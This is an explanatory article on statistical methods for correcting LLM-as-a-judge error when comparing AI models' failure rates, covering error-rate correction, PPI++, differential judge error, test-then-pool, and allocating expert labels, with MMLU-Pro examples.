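# Allocating expert validation labels across AI models and testing whether judge error differs between them

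## Judges, expert labels and comparisons between models

Researchers measure how often an AI model fails by running it on thousands of prompts and counting the bad outputs, such as wrong answers to exam questions, unsafe medical advice, or help with requests the model should have refused. Specialists could assess each output reliably, but they are slow and expensive, so many large evaluations use an automated judge, usually a second language model that reads each output and gives a verdict. Judges make systematic mistakes that distort the count. Researchers usually correct the count using expert labels for a small sample of the outputs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe the resulting data as a large set of outputs with verdicts only and a much smaller set with both a verdict and a human label.

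Comparing two models makes this harder. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model fails less often than its old one. Each model has produced 10,000 outputs, the judge has given a verdict on all 20,000, and the experts have time to label a few hundred. The company has to decide how many outputs from each model the experts should label, and which ones.

### Reading one table

Suppose experts had labelled every output of the old model, Model A. An expert label counts as the truth here, which assumes that experts agree or have a fixed way of settling disagreements. The invented counts below sort the outputs by expert label and by the judge's verdict. The judge "flags" an output by classing it as a failure.

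| Model A | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The failure rate is 10%, and the judge flags 12.5% of outputs (the flag rate). It flags 800 of the 1,000 failures, so its sensitivity is 0.80. It passes 8,550 of the 9,000 acceptable outputs, so its specificity is 0.95 and its false-positive rate is 0.05. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.75 here. A judge that flagged outputs by coin toss would flag failures and acceptable outputs equally often, so its J would be zero.

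Each column shows how likely an output is to be a failure given the judge's verdict. Of the 1,250 flagged outputs, 800 are failures, a precision of 0.64. Of the 8,750 unflagged outputs, 200 are failures, a missed-failure share of about 2.3%. Both figures depend on the model as well as the judge. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, graded 10,000 outputs from a model that fails 2% of the time, it would flag 160 failures and 490 acceptable outputs, and its precision would drop to about 0.25.

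From here on, "positive" means failure, just as it means disease in medicine. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses this coding, but many AI papers treat "correct" as the positive class, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. For example, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. That judge catches 70% of failures and passes 90% of acceptable outputs, so with failure as positive, its sensitivity is 0.7 and its specificity is 0.9. Youden's J is the same under either coding. Figures from papers that treat "correct" as positive are converted below.

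### From the flag rate to the failure rate

Every flagged output is either a failure that the judge caught or an acceptable output that it flagged by mistake. Adding the two shares gives

flag rate = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × false-positive rate.

For Model A this is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125. Collecting the terms that contain the failure rate turns the identity into a straight line:

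flag rate = false-positive rate + J × failure rate.

The line starts above zero because the judge flags some outputs even from a perfect model, and its slope is J, which is below one. The raw flag rate therefore overstates low failure rates and understates high ones, as Lee and colleagues show for accuracy. For this judge, false flags and missed failures cancel out at a failure rate of 20%.

Solving the line for the failure rate gives the error-rate correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

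failure rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / J.

Here (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 gives the true failure rate of 10%. The correction needs expert-labelled failures to estimate the judge's sensitivity and expert-labelled acceptable outputs to estimate its specificity. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the labelled outputs have a different failure rate from the outputs under study, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both sets. If so, an evaluator can measure the judge's error rates on one model and apply them to others (shared labels) instead of measuring them separately for each model (model-specific labels).

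A second route uses the columns of the table. The verdict-weighted estimate is

failure rate = flag rate × precision + (1 − flag rate) × missed-failure share,

or 0.125 × 0.64 + 0.875 × 0.023, again 10%. It needs labels on both flagged and unflagged outputs, and they must come from the model itself, since precision and missed-failure share change with the failure rate.

The third estimator, PPI++, is a refinement of prediction-powered inference that Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced. It starts from the failure rate among the labelled outputs and adjusts it for the luck of the draw:

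failure rate = failure rate among labelled outputs + λ × (flag rate on all outputs − flag rate among labelled outputs).

In this form it needs a random sample of the model's own outputs. The number λ sets how far to trust the judge. At zero the formula ignores the verdicts, at one it is essentially plain prediction-powered inference, and any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The best λ for a two-way verdict is precision minus missed-failure share. (Chen and colleagues compare the labelled outputs with the unlabelled ones alone, so their best λ is slightly smaller.)

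The formulas are closely related, as a small example shows. Suppose experts label 200 random outputs of Model A and find 26 failures, where 20 would be expected. The judge had flagged 30 of these outputs, including 21 of the failures, and passed the other 170, including 5 failures. It flagged 15% of the sample but only 12.5% of all outputs, so the sample probably contains too many failures as well. All the formulas adjust for this by estimating a failure rate below the labelled 13%, and they differ only in how far below.

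| Estimate from the same 200 labels | λ | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 13.0% |
| Verdict-weighted, or PPI++ with the best λ | 0.67 | 11.3% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1 | 10.5% |
| Error-rate correction | 1.32 | 9.7% |

The verdict-weighted estimate and PPI++ agree exactly here because both take precision and missed-failure share from the same sample. Chen and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent in large samples and that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance when the items for expert labelling are chosen at random. The error-rate correction is closest to the truth in this example by luck. Its λ is 1/J, so it overcorrects for chance differences in the flag rate, increasingly so as the judge gets worse. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' replies, Chen and colleagues repeatedly used a random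 tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate averaged 0.27 to 0.30 in width with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with the error-rate correction.

The advantage of the error-rate correction is that it can reuse one model's expert labels for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ can do this too, but only with λ set to 1/J, which makes it identical to the error-rate correction. Reusing labels is valid only if the judge has the same error rates on both models.

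### When the judge errs differently on two models

If the judge's error rates are the same on both models, comparing uncorrected flag rates is fairly safe. Suppose Model A fails 10% of the time and the new model, Model B, fails 8%. With sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95 on both models, the judge flags 12.5% of A's outputs and 11.0% of B's. The measured difference is 1.5 points, which is the true difference multiplied by J (0.75). *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) discusses this result for disease rates in two populations and finds it somewhat reassuring, because misclassification shrinks the difference but, for any reasonable classifier, does not reverse it. The paper states that the formula assumes equal error rates in the two groups.

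Now suppose specificity on Model B is 0.92 instead of 0.95, perhaps because B's writing style triggers more false flags. The judge then flags 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.92 × 0.08 = 13.8% of B's outputs. This three-point gap in specificity is enough to make B, the better model, look worse by 1.3 points. Correcting B's flag rate with error rates measured on Model A makes the comparison even less accurate, since it puts B's failure rate at (0.138 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 11.7%. Recovering the true rate of 8% requires error rates measured on B itself.

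A judge has differential error when its sensitivity or specificity differs between the models being compared. When failures are rare, a gap in specificity biases the comparison more than an equal gap in sensitivity. At a failure rate of 10%, there are nine acceptable outputs for every failure, so a one-point gap in the false-positive rate moves the flag rate by 0.9 points, while a one-point gap in sensitivity moves it by 0.1. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, likewise traced most of the bias in comparisons of two proportions to false-positive rates, especially the difference between them.

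A comparison can also be misleading when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, study attempts to talk AI systems into harmful behaviour, counting each successful attack as a failure of the system. In their example, both systems have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates average 46% for one and 60% for the other. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. J is 0.6 for both, so comparing only accuracy or only J would not reveal the difference in judge error. They also cite an earlier finding of such a difference in practice, in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of replying for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models.

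### What the labels are for

An evaluator might want expert labels to estimate each model's failure rate, to estimate the difference between two models' failure rates, or to test whether the judge errs equally often on both models. A sample that suits one of these purposes may not suit the others.

If sharing labels between two models is justified, estimating the difference between their failure rates can take fewer labels than estimating both rates. Subtracting one corrected failure rate from the other cancels the judge's false-positive rate, leaving the difference in flag rates divided by J, the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better, and by how much, therefore needs a good estimate of J but not of its two components separately. With model-specific labels, the false-positive rates don't cancel, and independent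 errors in the two estimates add up.

Testing for equal judge error is more demanding. It requires comparing the judge's sensitivity between the models using only true failures, and its specificity using only acceptable outputs. A random sample of 200 labels from each of the two models above would contain about 20 failures from A and 16 from B, leaving the difference in sensitivity uncertain by roughly 26 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. The difference in specificity would be uncertain by about 5 points. Since a 3-point gap in specificity was enough to reverse the ranking, a sample of this size could easily miss a difference that makes the comparison wrong. In his own experiments, Fiedler estimates accuracy with only the labels that each method's budget allows, but checks the judge with all the labels he has for both models.

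### How experts can draw the sample

Random sampling is the simplest design, and every quantity in the two-by-two table can be estimated directly from its counts. Its weakness is that most of the labels go to outputs the judge correctly passed.

Sampling by verdict means deciding in advance how many flagged and how many unflagged outputs the experts will read. It requires no extra judging because the verdicts already exist, and AI evaluators already do it. For example, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) took 15 outputs from each of nine models and spread them across the judge's possible scores. Precision and missed-failure share remain valid whatever the split, but raw sensitivity and specificity do not. The best split depends on how mixed each group is.

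*An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of software that detects a disease from health records. The software flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers check 50 flagged patients, of whom 49 have the disease, and 50 unflagged patients, of whom 3 do. In this sample, the sensitivity is 49 out of 52, or 0.942. But each flagged patient in the sample represents 2 patients and each unflagged patient represents 20, so the 49 detected cases represent 98 and the 3 missed cases represent 60. The correct sensitivity is therefore 98 out of 158, or 0.620. Weighting each group by its true size removes the error, which statisticians call verification bias.

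Sampling by true class would mean choosing, say, 50 failures and 50 acceptable outputs. This suits the error-rate correction and any test of equal error, since it fixes the number of outputs behind each error rate. But nobody knows an output's true class until an expert has looked at it. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the best division of labels between correct and incorrect outputs, but they call it an "oracle allocation" and their comparison doesn't count the labels needed to find those outputs. For Model A, finding 50 failures would take about 500 random labels. Reading only flagged outputs would find 50 failures after about 78 labels, but the judge has by definition caught all of them, so its estimated sensitivity would be 100% however many failures it had missed.

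## One labelled model or two in a comparison on exam questions

An evaluator who labels only one of two models halves the expert work, but has to assume that the judge errs equally often on both. Fiedler measured what happens when that assumption fails. He compared two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The benchmark's answer key stood in for the expert, so he knew which outputs were correct and could check every estimate against the truth.

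The judges were Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Each received the question and a model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and assessed whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Neither was very good at this, with J ranging from 0.09 to 0.67 depending on the subject, the judge and the model.

### Four ways to spend the labels

In each subject, Fiedler set aside a random third of the questions to measure the judge's errors and kept the rest as a test set. In mathematics, that left about 430 questions for labelling. He then compared four designs.

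| Design | Labelled answers | Labels in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Shared correction | Qwen's, on the whole labelling set | about 430 |
| Model-specific correction | Both models', on the whole set | about 860 |
| PPI++, half set | Both models', on a random half of the set | about 430 |
| PPI++, full set | Both models', on the whole set | about 860 |

The shared correction represents a company that has already labelled its current model's answers and has no budget to label the challenger's. It uses the same number of labels as PPI++ on the half set, so the two designs can be compared fairly.

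### Where the bias comes from

When an evaluator corrects Gemma's flag rate with error rates measured on Qwen, any flags beyond those the judge would have given if it treated Gemma like Qwen end up in the estimate. If each gap is the judge's rate on Gemma minus its rate on Qwen, then

surplus flags = failure rate × sensitivity gap − (1 − failure rate) × specificity gap,

where the failure rate is Gemma's true one. The minus sign is there because a judge with higher specificity flags fewer acceptable outputs. The error-rate correction then divides the surplus by the J measured on Qwen:

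bias in Gemma's failure rate = surplus flags / J.

Fiedler derives the same formula in terms of accuracy. Sharing is dangerous with a weak judge because the formula divides by J. The flag rate rises by only J points for each extra point of true failures, so the correction converts each surplus flag into 1/J failures. A surplus of 3 points becomes a bias of 3.3 points when J is 0.9, 6 points when J is 0.5 and 15 points when J is 0.2.

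The shared correction also cannot reverse a ranking, because it only divides the raw difference in flag rates by J, which is positive. If the raw verdicts rank the two models in the wrong order, the shared correction keeps that order and widens the margin.

PPI++ offers no way round this, because it becomes the error-rate correction when labels are shared. With labels on Qwen only, its estimate of Gemma's failure rate is

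Qwen's labelled failure rate + λ × (Gemma's flag rate − flag rate in Qwen's labelled sample).

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, their flag rates differ on average by J times the difference in their failure rates, so λ must be 1/J for the estimate to be right on average. In Qwen's labelled sample, the failure rate is exactly (flag rate − false-positive rate) / J, because all these numbers come from the same table. Substituting this into the estimate cancels Qwen's flag rate and leaves (Gemma's flag rate − false-positive rate) / J.

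With Gemma's own labels, λ can shrink when the judge is poor. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers. The best λ there is about 0.08, so PPI++ gives the judge almost no weight. By contrast, 1/J is above 10.

### Biology and mathematics

The table gives Gemma's lead, meaning its accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals. (Qwen's failure rate minus Gemma's is the same number.)

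| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
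| Model-specific correction | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| PPI++, half set | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| PPI++, full set | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but both judges' raw verdicts put it well behind Qwen. The shared correction divided the raw gap of −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38, which gave −33. An evaluator with labels only for Qwen would have reported that the better model was much worse, with an interval far from zero.

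The cause was false flags. Both judges wrongly flagged about 25% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, while Mistral Large flagged 1% of Qwen's and Gemma 4 flagged 2.5%. This does not fit the explanation in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) that judge error can vary between models because a judge can be overconfident in answers from its own model family. Gemma 4 belongs to the same family as Gemma 3, yet it flagged Gemma 3's correct answers as often as Mistral Large did. The agreement between two unrelated judges suggests that something in Gemma 3's answers caused the flags. Perhaps Gemma 3 often picked the right letter after thin reasoning, which a judge that never sees the letter would mark as a failure, but Fiedler does not test this.

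Labelling both models removed the confident wrong answer, but the model-specific correction was useless in biology, where Gemma's J was so close to zero that the interval for its accuracy ran from 0 to 100%. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about three times the true size, and three of its four intervals miss the true value. Fiedler takes this as a warning that no estimator is safe with such a poor judge. The poor judge can't be the whole explanation, because PPI++ is right on average with any judge as long as the labelled sample is random. All four estimates rest on the same random third of 717 questions, so the misses amount to only one, though it is large for chance alone.

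In mathematics, the shared correction again put Gemma clearly behind, although the two models were practically tied and the judges were better, with J between 0.40 and 0.67. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's failure rate was 26.2%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 6.0 points lower on Gemma than on Qwen. The surplus is 0.262 × (−0.060) + 0.738 × 0.060, or 2.9 points, and dividing by Qwen's J of 0.52 gives a bias of about 5.5 points. Fiedler's own calculation gives 5.4 points, out of a total error of 7.3 points in Gemma's estimated accuracy. He attributes the rest to noise in the labelled sample.

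The interval around −8.9 accounts for chance variation in the raw difference and in Qwen's J, but not for any difference in judge error between Qwen and Gemma. Nearly all of its width comes from the raw difference, so labelling ten times as many of Qwen's answers would barely have narrowed it.

Fiedler's simulations show the same mechanism. He fixed the true difference at 5 points, gave the judge a J of 0.3 on one model, and raised its J on the other in steps. By the time the gap in J reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the true difference than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

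### What a test on J misses

Fiedler proposes checking the difference in J between the models before sharing labels. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, sharing cannot be justified. He calls an interval that includes zero necessary but not sufficient for sharing, and the mathematics case shows why. The table below splits the difference in J into its two parts for the four subjects he studied. The last column gives the error of the shared correction, which is its estimate of Gemma's lead minus the true lead. All figures are in percentage points.

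| Subject and judge | Sensitivity gap | Specificity gap | Gap in J | Error when sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | −4.7 (−20.1 to +10.3) | −24.2 (−30.7 to −17.9) | −28.9 (−45.6 to −12.5) | −37.8 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | −11.8 (−26.2 to +2.5) | −22.9 (−29.3 to −16.6) | −34.7 (−50.5 to −19.0) | −26.6 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | −6.0 (−18.6 to +7.0) | −6.0 (−9.9 to −2.1) | −11.9 (−25.3 to +1.6) | −9.2 |
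| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +1.1 (−8.7 to +10.8) | −4.1 (−8.7 to +0.5) | −3.0 (−14.0 to +8.2) | −6.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | −15.9 (−24.5 to −7.3) | +5.5 (−5.2 to +16.2) | −10.4 (−24.5 to +3.8) | +19.6 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | −2.5 (−7.8 to +2.8) | −3.8 (−13.1 to +5.1) | −6.2 (−17.6 to +4.7) | +1.7 |
| Law, Mistral Large | −6.2 (−13.9 to +1.4) | +2.0 (−6.5 to +10.2) | −4.2 (−15.2 to +7.1) | +10.0 |
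| Law, Gemma 4 | −1.2 (−9.4 to +6.8) | −8.2 (−17.0 to +0.6) | −9.4 (−21.2 to +2.6) | −10.7 |

In mathematics, with Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for the difference in J between Gemma and Qwen includes zero, but the interval for the difference in specificity does not. The judge wrongly flagged 11.3% of Gemma's correct answers and 5.3% of Qwen's. The difference in J is less precise because J also depends on sensitivity, which is measured on failures. Only about a quarter of the answers were failures, so the interval for the difference in sensitivity is three times as wide as the one for specificity.

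Engineering under Mistral Large has the same pattern with the two rates swapped. The judge caught 64% of Gemma's failures and 80% of Qwen's, a clear difference, while the interval for J again includes zero. The two gaps also partly offset each other in J, as they did fully in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues. But the judge's lower sensitivity and higher specificity on Gemma both lead it to flag fewer of Gemma's answers, so both make Gemma look better. The shared correction turned Gemma's true lead of 1.2 points into 20.8.

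Testing two rates instead of one produces more false alarms, but these two findings are strong enough to hold despite that. The specificity gap in mathematics is about 3.0 standard errors from zero, and the sensitivity gap in engineering is about 3.6. The corresponding gaps in J are only 1.7 and 1.4 standard errors from zero.

Separate tests can also miss differences in judge error. With Gemma 4 as the judge in mathematics, neither rate differed significantly, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. In law, J was as low as 0.14, and no test found a difference under either judge. The shared correction was off by about 10 points with one judge and by about 11 in the opposite direction with the other.

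### Sharing because a test found nothing

Sharing the labels whenever a test finds no difference in judge error is an unreliable rule. Statisticians have long known that using a preliminary test to decide whether to pool data causes problems. *On a Preliminary Test for Pooling Mean Squares* (Paull, 1950) examined the practice of testing whether two variance estimates agree before merging them. Preliminary tests at the 5% or 25% level often distorted the final test enough to produce wrong conclusions.

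Clinical researchers call the rule test-then-pool. Investigators whose trial has few control patients borrow controls from an earlier trial if the two control groups do not differ significantly. *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials* (Viele et al., 2014) reviews the design and bases the decision to borrow on how likely the investigators think it is that the groups are similar enough. Labels on Qwen correspond to the earlier trial's control patients.

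The obvious flaw is low power. Yang, Liu and Evans (2026), in *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool*, point out that a test may fail to reject simply because the sample is small, and that an ordinary significance test does not limit how often investigators pool groups that differ. Investigators want to borrow data in the first place because their samples are small.

A less obvious flaw is that passing the test does almost nothing to reduce the bias. In *Considerations for pooling real-world data as a comparator cohort*, Backenroth, Royce and colleagues (2023) simulated a trial in which the treatment had no effect and 50% of patients responded. The comparison patients came from two sources of 25 each. One source had the correct 50% response rate, and bias lowered the rate in the other. The simulated investigators pooled the sources unless a test at the 10% level found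 a difference.

| True rate in the biased source | How often the sources passed the test | False findings after passing | False findings if always pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no bias) | 94% | 4% | 4% |
| 40% | 87% | 6% | 6% |
| 30% | 67% | 14% | 13% |
| 20% | 36% | 30% | 27% |

Sources that differed by as much as 30 points still passed the test 36% of the time, and pooling them after a pass was no more trustworthy than pooling without a test. Backenroth and colleagues explain this with two sources whose true rates are 50% and 40%. The observed rates were probably both near 45% if the sources pass, and near 50% and 40% if they fail. The average is 45% in either case, which is 5 points too low for the source whose true rate is 50%.

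The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to judges. The test uses the labelled questions, while the flag rates that need correcting come from other questions. If the judge seems, by chance, to treat both models alike in the labelled sample, all of Gemma's surplus flags remain in the test set.

A stricter final test does not fix the rule either. Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, consider a trial of 40 children meant to show a response rate above 20%. On its own, the trial needs 13 responders. Suppose 12 of 40 adults responded to the same drug in an earlier trial, and the investigators pool adults and children unless a test at the 20% level finds a difference between them. Then 11 responding children are enough. But if the children's true response rate is only 20%, the chance of wrongly declaring success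 rises from about 4% to about 16%. Tightening the final test to bring that chance back under 5% moves the threshold back to 13, and the benefit of the adult data disappears. Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever a most powerful test exists, no method of borrowing fixed outside data gains power under strict control of false findings. Any benefit from borrowing therefore has to come from good reasons to believe that the groups are alike.

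Test-then-pool is still better than pooling without a test. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2022), a review of trials that add new treatments over time, notes that test-then-pool's rate of false findings stays bounded. Under some other methods, the rate approaches 100% as the groups drift apart. A preliminary test usually catches large differences, as it would have in biology. The errors come mainly from moderate differences, like those in mathematics, which the test can miss.

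One fix is to use an equivalence test, which initially assumes that the groups differ by at least some margin. Investigators pool the groups only if the data rule out a difference that large. This limits how often they pool groups that differ by more than the margin. Yang and colleagues add that similar groups are not identical, so the final analysis still has to allow for the remaining difference.

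Showing that judge error differs between models by less than a useful margin takes many labels. If an evaluator of the mathematics comparison under Mistral Large will accept 2 points of bias, the specificity gap must be below 0.02 × 0.52 / 0.74, or about 1.4 points, even if sensitivity is equal. With about 430 labels per model, the standard error of that gap was 2 points. An equivalence test at the 5% level would need about 2,400 labels per model, even if the observed gap were exactly zero. With that many labels on both models, PPI++ could estimate Gemma's lead to within about 2 points without sharing anything between the models.

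A yes-or-no decision also discards information. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) criticises test-then-pool for ignoring how far apart the groups are, and lists newer methods that weigh bias against variance. A simple version for judges is to calculate an interval for the bias. In mathematics under Mistral Large, the two measured gaps are compatible with a bias in Gemma's failure rate from about −3 to +14 points, if the errors in the two gaps are roughly independent. An evaluator who saw that range would not report a lead of a few points from shared labels, regardless of the result of the test on J.

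### When sharing pays

If judge error is stable across models, sharing labels between them is worthwhile. In simulated trials in *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes*, pooling current controls with earlier ones raised power by 11.2% when the two groups matched. When they did not match, the rate of false findings rose from the intended 5% to between 7.2% and 42.2%. The gain from sharing could be larger in AI evaluation, because one set of labels can serve any number of models. After the first model, each new one requires only running the judge.

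Sharing the correction worked for engineering with Gemma 4 as the judge. Both gaps were small, and the shared correction put Gemma's lead at 2.9 points (−4.6 to +10.8) when the truth was 1.2. PPI++ with the same number of labels gave 5.5 points, with a slightly wider interval. The raw verdicts were closer still, at 1.2, although the judge understated each model's accuracy by about 15 points. Fiedler calls that luck, which seems too harsh, since a judge that errs equally on two models with nearly the same failure rate will misjudge both by nearly the same amount, and the errors will cancel in the comparison. But an evaluator with labels on Qwen alone could not have known that engineering with Gemma 4 was such a case and engineering with Mistral Large was not.

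Sharing is also less risky when the models differ by far more than any plausible bias, or when the judge is very good, because J is then close to one and the bias stays close to the surplus of flags. Otherwise, the evaluator needs some labels on every model to find out whether sharing is safe, and Fiedler concedes that this reduces the saving. He expects the benefit to come later, once someone has established that a judge's error rates are stable across a particular set of models and can reuse them in further evaluations of those models. The rates don't cover a new model until experts have labelled some of its outputs too.

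## Splitting labels between flagged and unflagged outputs in an audit of two models

An evaluator labeling outputs from both models still has to choose which outputs the experts read. Even a mediocre judge's verdicts can guide that choice, because they divide each model's outputs into a small group where failures are common and a large group where they are rare.

A hypothetical audit shows how much this helps. Models A and B have each produced 10,000 outputs. A fails 2% of the time and B fails 1% of the time, both less often than in the earlier examples. The judge's sensitivity is 0.80 on A and 0.60 on B, and its specificity is 0.97 on A and 0.99 on B.

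| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged failures | 160 | 60 |
| Flagged acceptable outputs | 294 | 99 |
| Missed failures | 40 | 40 |
| Unflagged acceptable outputs | 9,506 | 9,801 |
| Flag rate | 4.54% | 1.59% |
| Precision | 35.2% | 37.7% |
| Missed-failure share | 0.42% | 0.41% |

The true gap between the models is 1 point, but the gap in flag rates is 2.95 points. The extra 1.95 points come entirely from false flags, because the judge wrongly flags 294 of A's outputs and 99 of B's.

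The cheapest remedy is to have experts read only flagged outputs and assume that the judge missed nothing. According to *The Incidence of Dementia in England and Wales*, many studies that screened people before diagnosing them, including ones in Rotterdam and France, made the equivalent assumption that nobody who passed the screening test had dementia. The English and Welsh researchers interviewed some of the people who passed their own test, and a small proportion had dementia. In the audit, the same assumption would put the failure rates at 1.6% for A and 0.6% for B. The difference between the rates would be right only because the judge happens to miss 40 failures on each model, and A would seem to fail 2.7 times as often as B instead of twice as often.

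### The best split within one model

The flagged and unflagged parts of the verdict-weighted estimate each contribute their own sampling error:

variance = flag rate² × precision × (1 − precision) / flagged labels + unflagged rate² × missed-failure share × (1 − missed-failure share) / unflagged labels.

A yes-or-no label that is "failure" with probability p has variance p × (1 − p) and standard deviation √(p × (1 − p)). A group's weighted spread is its share of the outputs multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels.

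| | Share of outputs | Standard deviation of one label | Weighted spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, flagged | 0.0454 | 0.478 | 0.0217 |
| A, unflagged | 0.9546 | 0.065 | 0.0617 |
| B, flagged | 0.0159 | 0.485 | 0.0077 |
| B, unflagged | 0.9841 | 0.064 | 0.0626 |

For Model A the variance is then 0.0217² / flagged labels + 0.0617² / unflagged labels. One more label in a group lowers the variance by roughly (weighted spread / labels)². Moving a label to the group with the larger reduction improves the estimate, so the best split makes the two reductions equal. This happens when each group gets labels in proportion to its weighted spread. Model A should have 0.0217 / (0.0217 + 0.0617), or 26%, of its labels on flagged outputs, and Model B should have 11%.

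These percentages depend on how predictable the labels are in each group and how large the group is. About one in three of A's flagged outputs is a failure, so each label is hard to predict and therefore informative. Only about one in 240 unflagged outputs is a failure, so most labels there just confirm what the evaluator expected. But the unflagged group is 21 times as large, so an error in its estimated failure rate affects the overall estimate 21 times as much. Flagged outputs make up 4.5% of A's outputs and get a much larger share of the labels, but most labels still go to unflagged outputs.

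The rule is known as Neyman allocation. Neyman (1934) rewrote the variance of a survey estimate so that only one term depended on how the sample was divided between groups, and showed that this term vanishes when each group's sample is proportional to its size times its standard deviation. His example was a Warsaw institute's enquiry into the Polish working class, where sampling districts with 60% workers at the same rate as districts with 5% made little sense. Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, point out that the Russian statistician Alexander Tchouproff had the idea first and that Neyman did not acknowledge this.

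### Splitting labels between the models

When a model's labels are split optimally between flagged and unflagged outputs, the variance of its estimated failure rate is the square of the sum of its weighted spreads, divided by its number of labels. That sum is 0.0834 for A and 0.0703 for B. If the evaluator wants to estimate the difference between the failure rates, the two variances add, and their total is smallest when each model gets labels in proportion to its sum of weighted spreads, which is 54% for A and 46% for B.

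Estimating the ratio of the failure rates requires a different split. An error of 0.2 points is a tenth of A's failure rate but a fifth of B's, so it distorts the ratio twice as much in B. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose variance is roughly the sum of the two squared relative errors. Dividing each model's sum by its failure rate gives 4.17 for A and 7.03 for B, so A gets 37% of the labels and B gets 63%.

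The choice of measure therefore decides which model gets more labels. How much precision depends on it is another matter. With 800 labels in total:

| Share of labels, A to B | Standard error of the difference | Standard error of the log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 54 to 46 (best for the difference) | 0.543 points | 0.418 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.545 points | 0.409 |
| 37 to 63 (best for the ratio) | 0.576 points | 0.396 |

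Splitting the labels to suit the difference when the evaluator wants the ratio, or the reverse, reduces precision by about 6%. Giving both models the same number of labels reduces it by less than 1% for the difference and about 3% for the ratio, so an evaluator who has not chosen between the two measures can split the labels equally. The ratio is very uncertain even with the best split. An estimate of 2.0 would have a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 4.3.

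### What 800 labels can detect

If the evaluator chooses to estimate the difference between the models, the 800 labels go to 113 flagged and 321 unflagged outputs of Model A, and to 40 flagged and 326 unflagged outputs of Model B. The standard error of the difference is then 0.54 points. If the experts had instead labelled 400 random outputs from each model and the evaluator had ignored the judge's verdicts, the standard error would have been 0.86 points.

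Part of that improvement comes from using the verdicts in the calculation, and part comes from using them to choose which outputs to label. The table shows the two effects separately. "Detecting" the gap means finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level.

| Design | Standard error with 800 labels | Chance of detecting the 1-point gap | Labels needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
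| Random labels, verdicts ignored | 0.86 points | 21% | 4,630 |
| Random labels, verdict-weighted estimate | 0.74 points | 27% | 3,460 |
| Neyman allocation by verdict and model | 0.54 points | 45% | 1,850 |

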